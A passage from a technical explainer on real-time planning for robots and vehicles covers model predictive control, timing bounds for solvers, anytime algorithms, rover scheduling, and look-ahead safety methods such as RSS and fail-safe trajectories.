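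In a simulation that paused while the planner worked, POMCP needed 175,000 branches per move to match the mice, which would take about 20 seconds at the measured speed. TLPPO needed about 100 branches. In the real arena, each planner controlled the prey for 100 runs, and the prey escaped about as often as the mice only under TLPPO.

The 1,750-fold difference is strong evidence that where a planner branches can matter more than how fast it runs. The comparison with mice is weaker evidence, since it involved two animals and one arrangement of obstacles, and the planners were given a model of the robot's behaviour that the mice had to learn. POMCP was also a weak baseline, judging by the results of Hoerger and colleagues. TLPPO never considers routes away from its chosen places, so if its map analysis misses a hiding place, TLPPO will not find it even with more planning time.

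### Optimising a single course of events

Model predictive control avoids the tree by predicting only one course of events. Starting from the estimated state *x*(0), the program chooses inputs *u*(0), …, *u*(*N* − 1) to minimise

ℓ(*x*(0), *u*(0)) + … + ℓ(*x*(*N* − 1), *u*(*N* − 1)) + *F*(*x*(*N*)).

Here ℓ is the cost of one step, *F* is an optional cost for the plan's final state, and the model gives the next state as *x*(*j* + 1) = *f*(*x*(*j*), *u*(*j*)). The inputs and states must stay within their limits, and the designer can also require the plan to end in a chosen set of states.

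Grüne (2013), in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, explains that this basic form assumes the model's errors are small enough to ignore. The plan does not include anything the environment might do on its own. If a gust pushes a drone sideways, the program accounts for it only in the next cycle, when it plans from the drone's new position.

The solver starts from a guess and improves it in repeated passes over the horizon, so the computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. *AccelMPC* (2026) reports 52.3 microseconds for each step of a pass with the program TinyMPC, and 3.33 microseconds with a chip configured for the task. Ten passes over ten steps therefore take about 5.2 and 0.33 milliseconds. Extending the horizon to 20 steps doubles these times, whereas it would make the earlier search tree 20¹⁰ times larger.

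As the horizon grows, a planner can run out of memory before it runs out of time. On one small microcontroller, the program in *NMPCM* (2025) failed beyond a horizon of 18 steps. On the same type of board, one of the solvers in *Lightweight Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous Attitude Synchronization* (2026) ran out of memory beyond a horizon of 15 steps, while another reached 30.

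Obstacles can bring back exponential growth. To avoid a rectangular no-fly zone, an aircraft must be beyond at least one of its four edges at every step. Over ten steps, that allows 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations of edges, though a good solver can rule out many of them together. *Coordinating Agile Systems through the Model-based Execution of Temporal Plans* (Léauté, 2005) describes a planner for fire-fighting drones that greatly reduces the work by dropping constraints that should not matter within the current horizon, such as time limits on events that are still out of reach. However, Léauté gives an example in which one of the rules for dropping constraints leads to a schedule that the aircraft cannot meet.

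A solver can also avoid the combinations by starting from a route on one side of the obstacle and improving only that. It may then return a poor route when a much better one exists on the other side. *CUDA MPC* (2026) lists such poor local solutions among the failures in its tests and finds that faster solving does not always improve control.

### New goals, maps and failures

An on-line planner takes the goal, the map and the machine's limits as inputs, so the agent can change any of them while running. Léauté's drones receive their goals as regions to reach within certain time limits, and the planner computes new routes when the environment changes. The planners in the predator experiment could use a new arrangement of obstacles as soon as they had its coordinates.

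An agent that plans on line can handle some failures by changing the limits it plans with. If a motor loses half its force, a model predictive controller can halve the limit on that input and use the new limit from the next cycle. A stored control law would still assume the old limit. However, the agent must first detect the failure, and there may be no acceptable plan within the new limit.

On-line planning can also produce responses that nobody wrote down. Hoerger and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a hall with 300 people, some shy and some curious enough to approach it. The robot could shout to make people back away, and it inferred their characters from how they moved. On average, it crossed in 77 steps with 2.6 shouts among shy people, and in 124 steps with 12.3 shouts among curious people. The robot chose when to shout without a written rule, but its model had to include both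 characters and the effect of shouting.

### Plans that stop too soon

An agent that plans only to a finite horizon may enter a state from which it can no longer avoid harm, as the delivery cart did when it looked only one step ahead and took the ramp. It may also stay safe but never reach its goal.

Suppose a robot is two metres from its charger, with a barrier in between. The only route round the barrier takes six steps, which leave the robot 3, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 metres from the charger. The cost of each step is the distance at the start of that step. Going round costs 2 + 3 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15, and nothing after that. Standing still costs 2 per step, which is 14 over seven steps and 16 over eight. A planner with a horizon of two to seven steps therefore keeps the robot where it is. Replanning does not help, because the robot is in the same state every time.

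If the designer requires every plan to end at the charger, a six-step horizon is enough, because going round is then the only permitted plan. With five steps, the planner finds no plan, which at least reveals the problem. Grüne shows that, under certain conditions on the costs, a long enough horizon can also bring the agent to its target without this requirement.

### Replanning without ever arriving

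An agent can fail to reach its goal even if every plan it makes is correct. Jonsson and Bäckström illustrate this with two facts, *p* and *q*, that can each be true or false. The goal is to make *p* true, which the agent can do directly whenever *p* is false. It can also switch *q* on and off, which has no bearing on the goal. Suppose the planner returns these plans:

| Current state | Plan | Step executed |
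|---|---|---|
| *p* false, *q* true | make *q* false, then make *p* true | make *q* false |
| *p* false, *q* false | make *q* true, then make *p* true | make *q* true |

Either plan reaches the goal if the agent carries it out in full. But an agent that replans after every step switches *q* off and on forever. A run-time check of each plan would find nothing wrong, because the fault is in the sequence of plans.

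The problem disappears if the planner always returns a shortest plan. Here, that plan is just to make *p* true. Each step of a shortest plan brings the agent one step closer to the goal, so the agent must reach it, provided that the world behaves as the model predicts. Grüne's proof for MPC with a required end state relies on a similar argument about cost. For the robot with the six-step horizon, the cost of the best remaining plan falls from 15 to 13, 10, 6, 3, 1 and 0.

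A planner that has to stop at a deadline, or that samples only part of the tree, may not find a shortest plan. It can keep the rest of its previous plan and replace it only when it finds a shorter one or the old one no longer works. The number of remaining steps then falls in every cycle, except when the environment invalidates the plan. If the environment keeps invalidating plans, the agent may never reach its goal.

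## Bounding the time an on-line planner takes

An agent whose planner runs out of time can keep following its previous plan, but the designer still has to know how often the planner will be late. If a car plans ten times a second and each plan has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being late, about 3.6 plans an hour will be late. Sifakis asks for a failure rate of about 10⁻⁸ an hour, which is 360 million times lower.

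A late plan does not necessarily cause a crash, however, because the car can hold its last command or take the next step of the old plan until the new one arrives. At 50 km/h, the car travels 1.4 metres during a one-cycle delay, which matters only if it needed to brake or swerve within that distance. But the car would meet Sifakis's figure only if no more than one late plan in 360 million led to a failure.

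Late plans also tend to come at dangerous moments. *EIQP* (Wu, Xiao and Braatz, 2025) points out that a solver often needs more iterations just after a sudden disturbance, and that a car or drone in a sharp turn may leave its path if the solver stops too soon. A designer therefore can't multiply the chance of a late plan by the chance of danger as if they were independent.

At the rate measured in *Quantile-Based Command-Reserve MPC for Current-Command Gimbal Pointing*, the motorised mount would overrun its 10-millisecond cycle about 2,860 times an hour. The timer stopped before the program wrote its log, so this count excludes any overruns caused by logging.

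### Finding the worst case

A program's running time depends on its input and on the state of the processor when the program starts. Two main methods estimate the longest time it can take. Static analysis uses the program's code and a model of the processor to calculate a time that no path through the program can exceed. Measurement records the longest time observed when the program runs on the real hardware, but it can't cover every input and processor state.

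Caches make both methods harder. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Suppose a planner reads memory a million times, and a read takes 1 nanosecond from the cache and 100 nanoseconds from main memory. The reads take about 2 milliseconds if 99% come from the cache, and 100 milliseconds if none do. A static tool has to assume the slow case for every read it cannot prove is fast. Pipelines, which start one instruction before the last has finished, also make the time depend on what the processor did earlier.

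The resulting bound can be far too high even on a simple chip. In *Exact Worst-Case Execution-Time Analysis for Implicit Model Predictive Control*, a commercial static tool gave a bound of 5.7 million processor cycles (68 milliseconds on an 84 MHz microcontroller) for a controller that balances a pendulum on a cart. The true worst case was 136,809 cycles (1.6 milliseconds). A designer who relied on the tool could run the controller only 14 times a second, although the chip is fast enough for about 600.

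The smaller figure is exact only if the program starts from a known processor state and runs without interruption. The experimenters arranged the known state by emptying the chip's small instruction cache before each run. A complete vehicle controller must also handle sensor signals, so the designer must either block interruptions while the planner runs or add their longest possible duration to the bound.

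On a multicore processor, programs on different cores share memory and often a cache. A planner that meets its deadline when tested alone may miss it when a camera program on another core fills the shared cache. Designers can reserve part of the cache and a share of the memory traffic for the planner, though this reduces average speed somewhat. Graphics processors are harder to analyse, because thousands of threads compete for memory and manufacturers publish little about how the hardware schedules them. The parallel planners that gain most from these processors therefore have running times that are among the hardest to bound.

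### Counting iterations in advance

Most solvers repeat the same calculation until the answer is good enough. If each iteration takes a bounded time, the designer only has to bound the number of iterations.

Active-set solvers, a common choice for model predictive control, start from a guess about which limits bind, treat those limits as equations, and solve them. They then add or drop one limit at a time until the answer is consistent. In theory, the number of iterations can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. But in a given linear controller, only the state and the target change between cycles, so a designer can work out beforehand what the solver will do in every case.

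For the one-dimensional controller with inputs between −1 and 1, the solver first ignores both limits and gets *u* = −*x*/2. If *x* lies between −2 and 2, this input is allowed and the solver stops after one iteration. Otherwise, it adds the limit that the input breaks and stops after the second iteration. Two iterations are therefore enough for every state.

In 2017, Gionata Cimini and Alberto Bemporad published a method that does this automatically for a widely used active-set solver. *A Unifying Complexity Certification Framework for Active-Set Methods for Convex Quadratic Programming* (Arnström and Axehill, 2020) extends the approach to a larger family of solvers. Its algorithm follows the solver for a whole region of states at once and splits the region whenever the solver's next step would differ between states. The solver goes through the same sequence of steps for every state in each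 resulting region.

Arnström and Axehill applied the certification method to a model of an F-16 aircraft with ten parameters, five decisions and 12 constraints. The analysis took about nine minutes and showed that one type of solver needed up to 24 iterations. Random sampling for the same length of time never found a case that needed more than 15. To check that the certified maximum was not an overestimate, they ran the solver on a state from the worst region. Testing on random states alone would have led the designer to underestimate the worst case.

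The exact timing of the pendulum controller builds on this method. The solver executes the same instructions for every state in a region, so timing one state from each region on the real chip is enough. The experimenters then timed a million random states, and every result matched the prediction.

| Horizon | Regions | Worst-case time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 2,003 | 0.58 milliseconds |
| 10 steps | 89,149 | 1.6 milliseconds |
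| 14 steps | 1,543,888 | 3.8 milliseconds |

The number of regions grows very quickly, much as it does in explicit control laws. But the designer needs these regions only for the analysis, so the vehicle does not have to store them.

Rounding errors can make a certified iteration count wrong. *Lift, Partition, and Project* (2022) points out that earlier certificates assumed exact arithmetic. In the worst case, a solver certified to finish in a finite number of iterations could cycle through the same guesses forever on a real processor.

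Wikner, Arnström and Axehill (2026) applied these methods to a palm-sized drone in *On Real-Time Feasibility of High-Rate MPC*. The drone's controller has 12 state variables, plans 15 steps ahead and runs 500 times a second on a 168 MHz microcontroller, so each plan must take less than 2 milliseconds. A box around every state recorded in a test flight would also include many states that the drone never reaches. Wikner and colleagues therefore rotated the box to fit the recorded states more closely, added a margin, and certified the solver for this smaller set.

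The certificate does not cover a drone that a gust has thrown outside that set, when it may need its controller most. Wikner and colleagues also relaxed some of the formal assumptions about the processor's state, because the drone runs a real-time operating system. They did not account for the processor's limited arithmetic precision, so their result is a well-designed timing test rather than a complete proof.

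### Bounds from a formula

First-order solvers repeatedly take a short step that lowers the cost, then reset any input that exceeds its limit to that limit. Stefan Richter, Colin Jones and Manfred Morari derived iteration bounds for a fast version of this method, for controllers with input limits. If *κ* is the ratio of the cost function's largest curvature to its smallest, each iteration multiplies the bound on the remaining error by 1 − 1/√*κ*. To shrink the error bound by a factor of a million, the solver needs at most 132 iterations when *κ* is 100 and 1,375 when *κ* is 10,000.

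The bound therefore depends on the numerical values in the problem as well as its size. This is acceptable for a linear controller whose cost function never changes, but many nonlinear controllers build a new approximation of the vehicle in every cycle, which can change *κ* while the vehicle is moving.

Interior-point solvers keep away from the edges of the permitted region until they are close to the best plan, and for some of them the number of iterations depends only on the problem's size and the accuracy required. The EIQP solver of Wu, Xiao and Braatz always takes

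log((*n* + 1)/*ε*) / −log(1 − 0.414213/√(*n* + 1))

iterations, rounded up, where *n* is the number of variables plus constraints and *ε* is the permitted error. With *n* = 99 and *ε* = 10⁻⁶, it takes 436. With *n* = 399, it takes 947, but each iteration also takes about 64 times as long, so the whole calculation takes about 139 times as long. Within the same number of iterations, the solver also detects when no plan satisfies all the limits, so the agent does not wait for a plan that cannot exist.

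In another F-16 example, on an Apple M4 desktop processor, EIQP took 8.7 milliseconds with a horizon of ten steps, 47.6 with 20 and 86.3 with 25. The controller had 50 milliseconds per cycle, so 20 steps would just fit. But with horizons of 15 steps or more, the solutions were not accurate enough and the aircraft slightly exceeded its limits. Wu, Xiao and Braatz recommended a horizon of ten steps.

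The proof for EIQP limits the number of iterations but not how long they take. In a cruise-control example, EIQP took 0.065 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.008, although every run used the same number of iterations. The EIQP paper describes 0.075 milliseconds as a certified limit, but this is only slightly more than one standard deviation above the average. A strict time limit would require a processor with predictable timing, as *A Quadratic Programming Algorithm with O(n^3) Time Complexity* (2025) acknowledges for certificates of this kind.

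A solver that is faster on average can have a longer guaranteed worst-case time. *A Time-certified Predictor-corrector IPM Algorithm for Box-QP* (Wu, Che and colleagues, 2025) compares a new solver with an earlier one on a problem with 40 variables. The old solver always took 202 iterations and 3.4 milliseconds. The new one averaged about 29 iterations and 0.66 milliseconds, which the paper describes as five times faster. The paper lists the new solver's worst case as 271 iterations, which would take about 6.1 milliseconds at the same time per iteration. The formula in its theorem gives 343 iterations for this problem, which would take 7.7 milliseconds. A designer who has to reserve time for the worst case would do better with the old solver.

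| Work | Problem | Processor | Iterations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Exact Worst-Case Execution-Time Analysis* | pendulum, 10 steps | 84 MHz microcontroller | exact for every state in the model | 1.6 ms, worst case |
| Wikner and colleagues | small drone, 15 steps | 168 MHz microcontroller | exact for states near a test flight | under 2 ms, with relaxed assumptions |
| *EIQP* | F-16, 20 steps | Apple M4 | fixed by a formula | 47.6 ms, measured |
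| Wu, Che and colleagues | wave control, 40 variables | Apple M4 | at most 271, as published | 0.66 ms, measured average |

The wave in the last row follows a nonlinear equation. The controller uses a technique called the Koopman operator to replace this equation with a larger linear model fitted to data. *Time-Certified and Efficient NMPC via Koopman Operator* (2026) applies the same kind of iteration bound to such controllers. The bound covers the time to solve the linear problem, but not the error in the model.

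### Stopping early with a usable plan

Nearly every solver lets the designer set a maximum number of iterations. Wu, Xiao and Braatz call this "cheating", because a solver that reaches the maximum may return a much worse plan than usual. They add that the standard proofs of stability and safety assume an exact solution in every cycle.

Pierre Scokaert, David Mayne and James Rawlings showed in 1999 that stability doesn't require the solver to find the best plan. The solver can start with the rest of the previous plan and add one action at the end that keeps the agent in the required end state or set. This extended plan already satisfies all the limits, so the solver can stop at any point and return either this plan or another permitted plan that scores at least as well on the planner's objective.

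As the robot follows its old plan around the barrier to its charger, the cost of the remaining plan falls with every step. The robot therefore reaches the charger even if the solver never has time to compute a new plan.

The method requires the agent to have a complete, permitted plan before it starts. It also requires a solver whose plans respect all the limits even if it is stopped early, and many solvers satisfy the limits only when they finish. If the world departs from the model, for example because a gust moves the agent, the rest of the old plan may no longer be permitted.

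*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving planner that can stop early without such a guarantee. It plans ten times a second, looks three seconds ahead and limits its solver to 90 milliseconds. If the solver reaches the limit, the planner takes the solver's best attempt and passes it through a model of the vehicle, so that the car can physically follow the result. But the planner treats avoiding collisions as a heavily weighted preference rather than a strict requirement, so an unfinished plan may allow a collision.

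In tests on 150 recorded traffic scenes, the median solve took 28 milliseconds and the longest took 104, overrunning the 100-millisecond cycle despite a 90-millisecond limit. One possible reason is that the limit applied to processor time, while the 104 milliseconds were elapsed time. Hajieghrary and colleagues describe the planner as a prototype that is neither hard real-time nor formally safe. According to *A Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Perspective on Gradient-Based Optimization* (2026), any nonlinear controller that acts on an interrupted optimisation needs separate certification.

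### Anytime algorithms and the factor of four

Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term "anytime algorithm" in the late 1980s for a program that has an answer ready whenever it is stopped and tends to improve the answer if it gets more time. Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein later distinguished interruptible algorithms, which can be stopped at any moment, from contract algorithms, which must be given their time allotment at the start and may have nothing useful to return if stopped sooner. A tree search whose depth is set to fit the available time is a contract algorithm.

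If the car always has 100 milliseconds, a contract algorithm is enough. But a pedestrian may step out while the program is partway through a one-second planning run, and it then needs an answer at a time nobody could have predicted. Russell and Zilberstein showed how to make any contract algorithm interruptible by running it for 1 millisecond, then again for 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keeping the latest completed answer.

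If the interruption comes just before the 64-millisecond run finishes, about 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 64 = 127 milliseconds have passed, and the best available answer comes from the 32-millisecond run. The program has used about 127/32, or 3.97, times as long as that run needed.

In general, suppose each run is *r* times as long as the one before. If the interruption comes just before the run of length *r*ᵏ finishes, the total time is (*r*ᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(*r* − 1), and the last completed run took *r*ᵏ⁻¹. The ratio between them is always less than

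*r*²/(*r* − 1)

and approaches this value as *k* grows. The expression is smallest at *r* = 2, where it equals 4. Tripling the allotment each time would give 4.5, because the program would spend too long on a run that it might not finish. Increasing it by half would also give 4.5, because the program would spend too long on short runs.

An interruptible planner built this way therefore needs a processor at most four times as fast to match a contract algorithm that knew the deadline. The result assumes that more time never makes the answer worse and that the interruption comes after the first run. It does not guarantee that the answer is good enough. If the contract algorithm needs 50 milliseconds to find a plan that avoids the pedestrian, the doubling version finds one only when its 64-millisecond run ends, at 127 milliseconds.

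### Planning while the agent acts

The planner can also run in the background while the agent acts on results it already has. Teichteil-Königsbuch, Lesire and Infantes, in *A generic framework for anytime execution-driven planning in robotics*, describe such a system for a search-and-rescue helicopter. The helicopter cannot plan its whole mission before take-off because it first has to scan the area for possible landing sites.

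One thread of the program works through a queue of planning requests in small chunks and copies each finished decision to a table. A second thread looks up the action for the current state in that table. If the table has no entry for that state, the program returns an action from a default policy, which covers every state the helicopter could reach and which the designers check before the mission. The deadline then applies to a table look-up rather than a search. Only one thread can use the table at a time, so the bound on the look-up has to include the longest time it might wait for the first thread to finish writing.

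The world changes while the planner works, so the planner should start from the state that the agent will be in when the plan is ready. A car that travels at 14 metres per second and takes a second to plan needs a plan that starts 14 metres ahead. If the prediction is wrong, the new plan may not contain the car's actual state, so the rescue system can request plans for several predicted states at once, including unlikely ones such as a fault.

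Planning in parallel doesn't make the planner faster. If an obstacle appears and the planner needs a second to respond, the car spends that second following its old plan or the default policy, so at least one of them has to be safe for that long.

### The Perseverance rover's planner

Designers can also simplify the planner until its workload is easy to bound. In 2017, Gregg Rabideau and Ed Benowitz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory described a prototype of the onboard scheduler for the Perseverance rover. The rover's radiation-resistant processor runs at up to 200 MHz and has many other tasks besides scheduling. The ground team sends a list of activities with priorities, permitted times and needs such as energy. The scheduler takes the activities in order of priority, finds the times that satisfy each one's constraints, and places it at one of them. It does not backtrack, so once it has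 placed an activity, it does not move or remove it during that run. It does a limited search when scheduling sleep periods and the heating that instruments need before use.

With 40 activities, the scheduler makes 40 main placements. If it compares each activity it places with every activity already on the schedule, it makes 780 comparisons. A program that tried every possible order would have to check 40!, or about 8 × 10⁴⁷, orders.

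However, the scheduler can miss schedules that exist. Suppose the rover has 100 minutes, the most important activity takes 60 minutes and can start at any time, and another takes 40 minutes and has to start immediately. If the scheduler puts the 60-minute activity first, it leaves out the 40-minute one, although both would fit if the 60-minute activity started at minute 40. The ground team can reduce such losses by testing different priorities in simulation before sending the list, which moves much of the search to computers on Earth.

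Even this scheduler takes long enough to affect the rover's day. Wayne Chi, Steve Chien and colleagues therefore used simulations in 2018 to compare ways of using the time freed when an activity ends early. The rover could reschedule at fixed intervals, reschedule whenever an activity ended early, or start later activities sooner without running the full scheduler again. They also prevented changes to activities that were about to start, so that the rover would not begin one while the scheduler was moving it. A planetary rover can wait for its scheduler because, unlike a car on a motorway, it can usually stand still safely.

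### Planners without a useful bound

Some planners have a time bound that is too large to be useful. For the aircraft that must avoid a no-fly zone, checking every combination of edges over ten steps would take more than 17 minutes at one millisecond each. Good solvers check far fewer combinations, but designers usually cannot prove how many a solver will have to check in the worst case.

*Reducing Combinatorial Redundancy in Mixed-Integer MPC via Ranking-Based Feasible-Set Restriction* (2026) measured such a planner on a battery whose cells can be connected in different ways. In a simulated standard driving cycle, the median solve took 219 milliseconds, but one in 20 took a second or more, and the solver explored up to 1,763 branches. With the choices restricted in advance, the solver never branched, and the longest solve took 105 milliseconds. That maximum was observed in one driving cycle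 and does not bound the solve time in others.

General-purpose nonlinear solvers, like the one in the driving planner, usually have no practical limit on how many iterations they need to reach a given accuracy. Planners that search for a complete sequence of actions face the PSPACE-complete problem described earlier, so their worst-case time can grow exponentially with the length of the problem's description.

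Planners that search a tree or choose a robot arm's grips and paths by random sampling are easy to stop on time, but designers usually have no practical bound on how long such a planner needs to find a good plan.

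## When a finite look-ahead is enough for safety

An agent can survive a late or mediocre plan as long as it still has a safe way to stop or turn away. For safety, the designer therefore only needs to know whether the next action will leave the agent such an option. Sifakis suggests that a short look-ahead can establish this for simple safety goals, but whether it can depends on what the designer requires of the look-ahead's last step.

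### A car that looks two seconds ahead

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second on a single-lane road. Its brakes start to act half a second after a reason to brake arises, and then slow the car by 5 metres per second every second. The car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres before the brakes act and 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres while braking, so it needs 50 metres and 4.5 seconds to stop.

The planner looks two seconds ahead and accepts any plan that is free of collisions up to that point. At constant speed, the car travels 40 metres in two seconds. If a fallen tree lies 45 metres ahead, the planner accepts a plan to drive on, although the car can no longer stop in time. The car would hit the tree at about 7 metres per second if it reacted now, and at 10 metres per second if it reacted only when the tree was 40 metres away.

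Roboticists call the car's situation an inevitable collision state, which *Inevitable collision states* defines as one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows. *The region of inevitable collision* notes that the set of such states grows dramatically with speed. For this car, the figures are:

| Speed | Stopping distance | Stopping time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 15 m | 2.5 s |
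| 20 m/s | 50 m | 4.5 s |
| 30 m/s | 105 m | 6.5 s |
| 40 m/s | 180 m | 8.5 s |

A slightly longer horizon does not solve the problem. With 2.5 seconds, the planner detects the tree at 50 metres, but it may then slow the car just enough to delay the collision past the horizon. To rule this out, it has to look ahead for the whole stopping time plus one planning step. That is 46 steps of 0.1 seconds each, and with three possible actions per step, there are about 9 × 10²¹ action sequences.

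Inevitable collision states are also difficult to compute exactly, because a vehicle that cannot stop in time may still be able to steer round the obstacle. According to *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, most approximations either are too conservative or fail to guarantee safety.

### Requiring every plan to end in a safe set

The designer can instead keep the search short and require every plan to end in a safe set. For a car on a road without other traffic, it is enough for the plan to end with the car stopped.

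If the agent starts with a plan of *N* actions that avoids harm and ends in the safe set, then after each step it can form another such plan by taking the rest of the old one and adding an action that keeps it in the set. By induction, the agent always has a safe plan to fall back on, a property control engineers call recursive feasibility. A solver can stop early for the same reason.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

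- The agent has a valid plan when it starts.
- Its actions have the effects that the model predicts, or the plan leaves a margin for the largest possible error.
- The space that the plan uses stays free, either because nothing else moves or because the plan allows for every movement that others could make.
- The limits on its actions do not tighten, as they would if the car drove onto ice.
- The agent really can stay in the safe set indefinitely.
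- It stores the old plan and can execute it without the planner's help.

The designer can store a braking manoeuvre, so the car does not have to search for a way to stop. Every 0.1 seconds, the program chooses an action for the next step and checks that the car could brake to a halt afterwards. At constant speed, the car travels 2 metres during the step and then needs 50 metres to stop, so the program checks for 52 metres of free road. If the car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during the step, it needs 52.9 metres in total. With three possible actions, the program makes three checks.

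Each check still looks 4.6 seconds ahead, but along only one course of events. The search can be one step deep because the designer has already worked out everything that follows that step.

### An aircraft that cannot stop

An aeroplane needs a different safe set because it falls if it stops. *Receding Horizon Path Planning with Implicit Safety Guarantees* (Schouwenaars, How and Feron, 2004) requires every plan to end in a "basis state", a state or motion that the vehicle can maintain indefinitely. For example, a helicopter can hover, and an aeroplane can fly in a circle if the whole circle is free of obstacles and lies within the area it can currently see.

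The simulated aircraft flies at 2 to 4 metres per second, turns by at most 30 degrees per second and sees obstacles up to 30 metres away. Its planning horizon is six steps of one second each. At full speed, its tightest circle is about 15 metres across and takes 12 seconds, twice the planning horizon. The planner checks the circle as a shape, so it does not need a longer horizon to cover it. It tests eight points on the circle and enlarges the obstacles to allow for the gaps between the points.

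Without the circle requirement, the aircraft flew into a dead end too narrow to turn round in. After 17 seconds, the planner could not find a plan, and the aircraft crashed. With the requirement, it took another route and reached its destination in 33 seconds. When Schouwenaars and colleagues widened the dead end, the aircraft flew in and circled there safely, but did not reach its destination.

The planner solved almost every problem within the one-second step on a 2 GHz desktop computer. When it missed that deadline, it had usually found a good plan already, and if not, the aircraft could follow the rest of the previous plan. The guarantee assumes that there are no disturbances and that nothing else moves within the visible area, so it would not cover wind or a second aircraft.

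### Branches that end at the horizon

Control theorists studied the same difficulty in discrete event systems, which, like the warehouse cart, change state through separate events. A supervisor for such a system can block only some events, called controllable events. In *Limited lookahead policies in supervisory control of discrete event systems*, Chung, Lafortune and Lin (1992) proposed a supervisor that builds a tree of the next *N* events, decides what to block, and repeats this after every event.

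Some branches reach the edge of the tree before it is clear whether they succeed or fail. A conservative supervisor treats these branches as failures, while an optimistic one treats them as successes. When the cart at the Depot looks only one round ahead, both routes are still unfinished. A conservative supervisor blocks both, so the cart delivers nothing, while an optimistic one allows both, including the ramp. *Extension Based Limited Lookahead Supervision of Discrete Event Systems* confirms that optimism can lead to violations, and avoids the choice by assuming that anything could happen beyond the edge.

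With a stored safe set, the cart's supervisor needs to look only one round ahead. If the designer has already established that the Depot and the corridor are safe, the supervisor can allow the corridor and block the ramp after that one-round check.

In a finite model, some finite look-ahead is long enough for safety even without a stored set. The elimination algorithm for safety games removes a state on its *n*th pass if the environment can force harm within *n* rounds. If the set of remaining states stops shrinking after *n* passes, a search of *n* + 1 rounds will find every action that makes harm unavoidable. The cart needs two passes, so three rounds are always enough. In a chain of 1,000 states that loses one state per pass, the search may have to look about 1,000 rounds ahead.

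### A formula for following another car

The 52-metre check assumes that the road ahead stays clear. If the car is following another one, the other car moves too, and it may brake at any moment. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, deal with this through Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. The minimum safe distance behind another car is

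*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*),

or zero if this is negative. Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *w* that of the front car. The rear car may accelerate at up to *a* during its response time *ρ* and then brakes at *b* or harder. The front car brakes at *B* at most. The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop in the worst case, and the last gives the distance the front car covers while stopping.

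With both cars at 20 metres per second, a response time of 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2 and *b* = 5, the result depends heavily on how hard the front car might brake:

| Hardest braking by the front car | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 21 m |
| 8 m/s² | 29 m |
| 10 m/s² | 34 m |
| no limit | 54 m |

While the distance is safe, the rear car can drive as it likes within its limits. When the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car must make a "proper response", which here means braking at *b* or harder after the response time. The proof is again by induction. Two cars cannot collide without first coming too close, and when they first come too close, the rear car still has just enough room to stop.

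Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed the rules so that a car can consider each of its neighbours separately and obey the strictest resulting limit on its acceleration. With ten cars nearby, that takes ten calculations. A planner that considered four possible reactions from each of those cars would have to check about a million combinations (4¹⁰) at every step.

The proof covers only the behaviour that the parameters allow. If a car keeps the 29-metre distance and the one in front brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the rear car hits it at about 7 metres per second in the worst case. Raising *B* covers more cases but makes the car keep larger gaps, and with no limit on *B* it would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should set these values. They accept that no car can avoid every accident, because a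 car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot prevent one of them from hitting it. Under RSS, a car must never cause an accident and must allow for reasonable mistakes by others.

### Fail-safe trajectories

RSS needs a separate rule for each type of situation. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, instead compute a new fallback manoeuvre in every planning cycle:

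1. For each road user, the program calculates every position that the person or vehicle could reach in the next few seconds.
2. It takes the first part of the route that the car's planner wants to follow and adds a fail-safe trajectory, such as braking or swerving onto the hard shoulder.
3. It checks that the space the car could occupy along this combined path, including steering errors, never overlaps with the space that others could reach.
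4. If the path passes, the car follows its first part and stores the rest. If not, the car executes the fail-safe trajectory from the previous cycle.

The stored trajectory plays the same role as the remainder of the old plan does in the induction proof. Pek and colleagues keep it in a separate memory so the car can still use it if the computer fails.

The reachable areas grow quickly. A car that can brake or accelerate at 8 metres per second squared may be anywhere within an 8-metre stretch after one second, a 32-metre stretch after two and, if nothing else limited its speed, a 128-metre stretch after four. The framework therefore checks only a short horizon, while the ordinary planner can look further ahead using the most likely behaviour of other road users. The framework also assumes at first that others obey certain traffic rules, such as not reversing in a lane. If a road user breaks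 one of these rules, the framework stops assuming that they will obey it.

Pek and colleagues tested the program on two scenes with a 1.4 GHz processor. On a motorway, with a four-second horizon, it took 16 milliseconds, including 11 to predict the other vehicles' movements. In a town, with a five-second horizon, it took 14 milliseconds, and the car avoided a pedestrian who walked out against a red light 20 metres ahead. These are measured times rather than upper bounds, but a late result only makes the car use its stored trajectory.

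The guarantee in the town scene depends on the assumption that pedestrians accelerate or slow down at no more than 0.6 metres per second squared. At that rate, someone standing at the kerb moves only 30 centimetres in the first second, so it would not cover a child who runs into the road.

*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) tested an earlier version of the method in drives with a real vehicle. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020) applied the later version to dangerous urban scenes recorded in real traffic. The car executed only safe trajectories, even with a planner that ignored all other road users. That is a demanding test of the safety layer, although recorded road users cannot react to the car.

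Stopping can be a bad way to end a plan, especially on a motorway. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would normally blame the driver behind for a rear-end collision, but the passengers could still be hurt. *SanDRA* (2025) checks the decisions of a language model that drives a simulated car. Instead of stopping at the end of the horizon, the car can switch to a cruise controller that provably keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. The safe set then consists of states in which the car is still moving.

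### Shields and small probabilities

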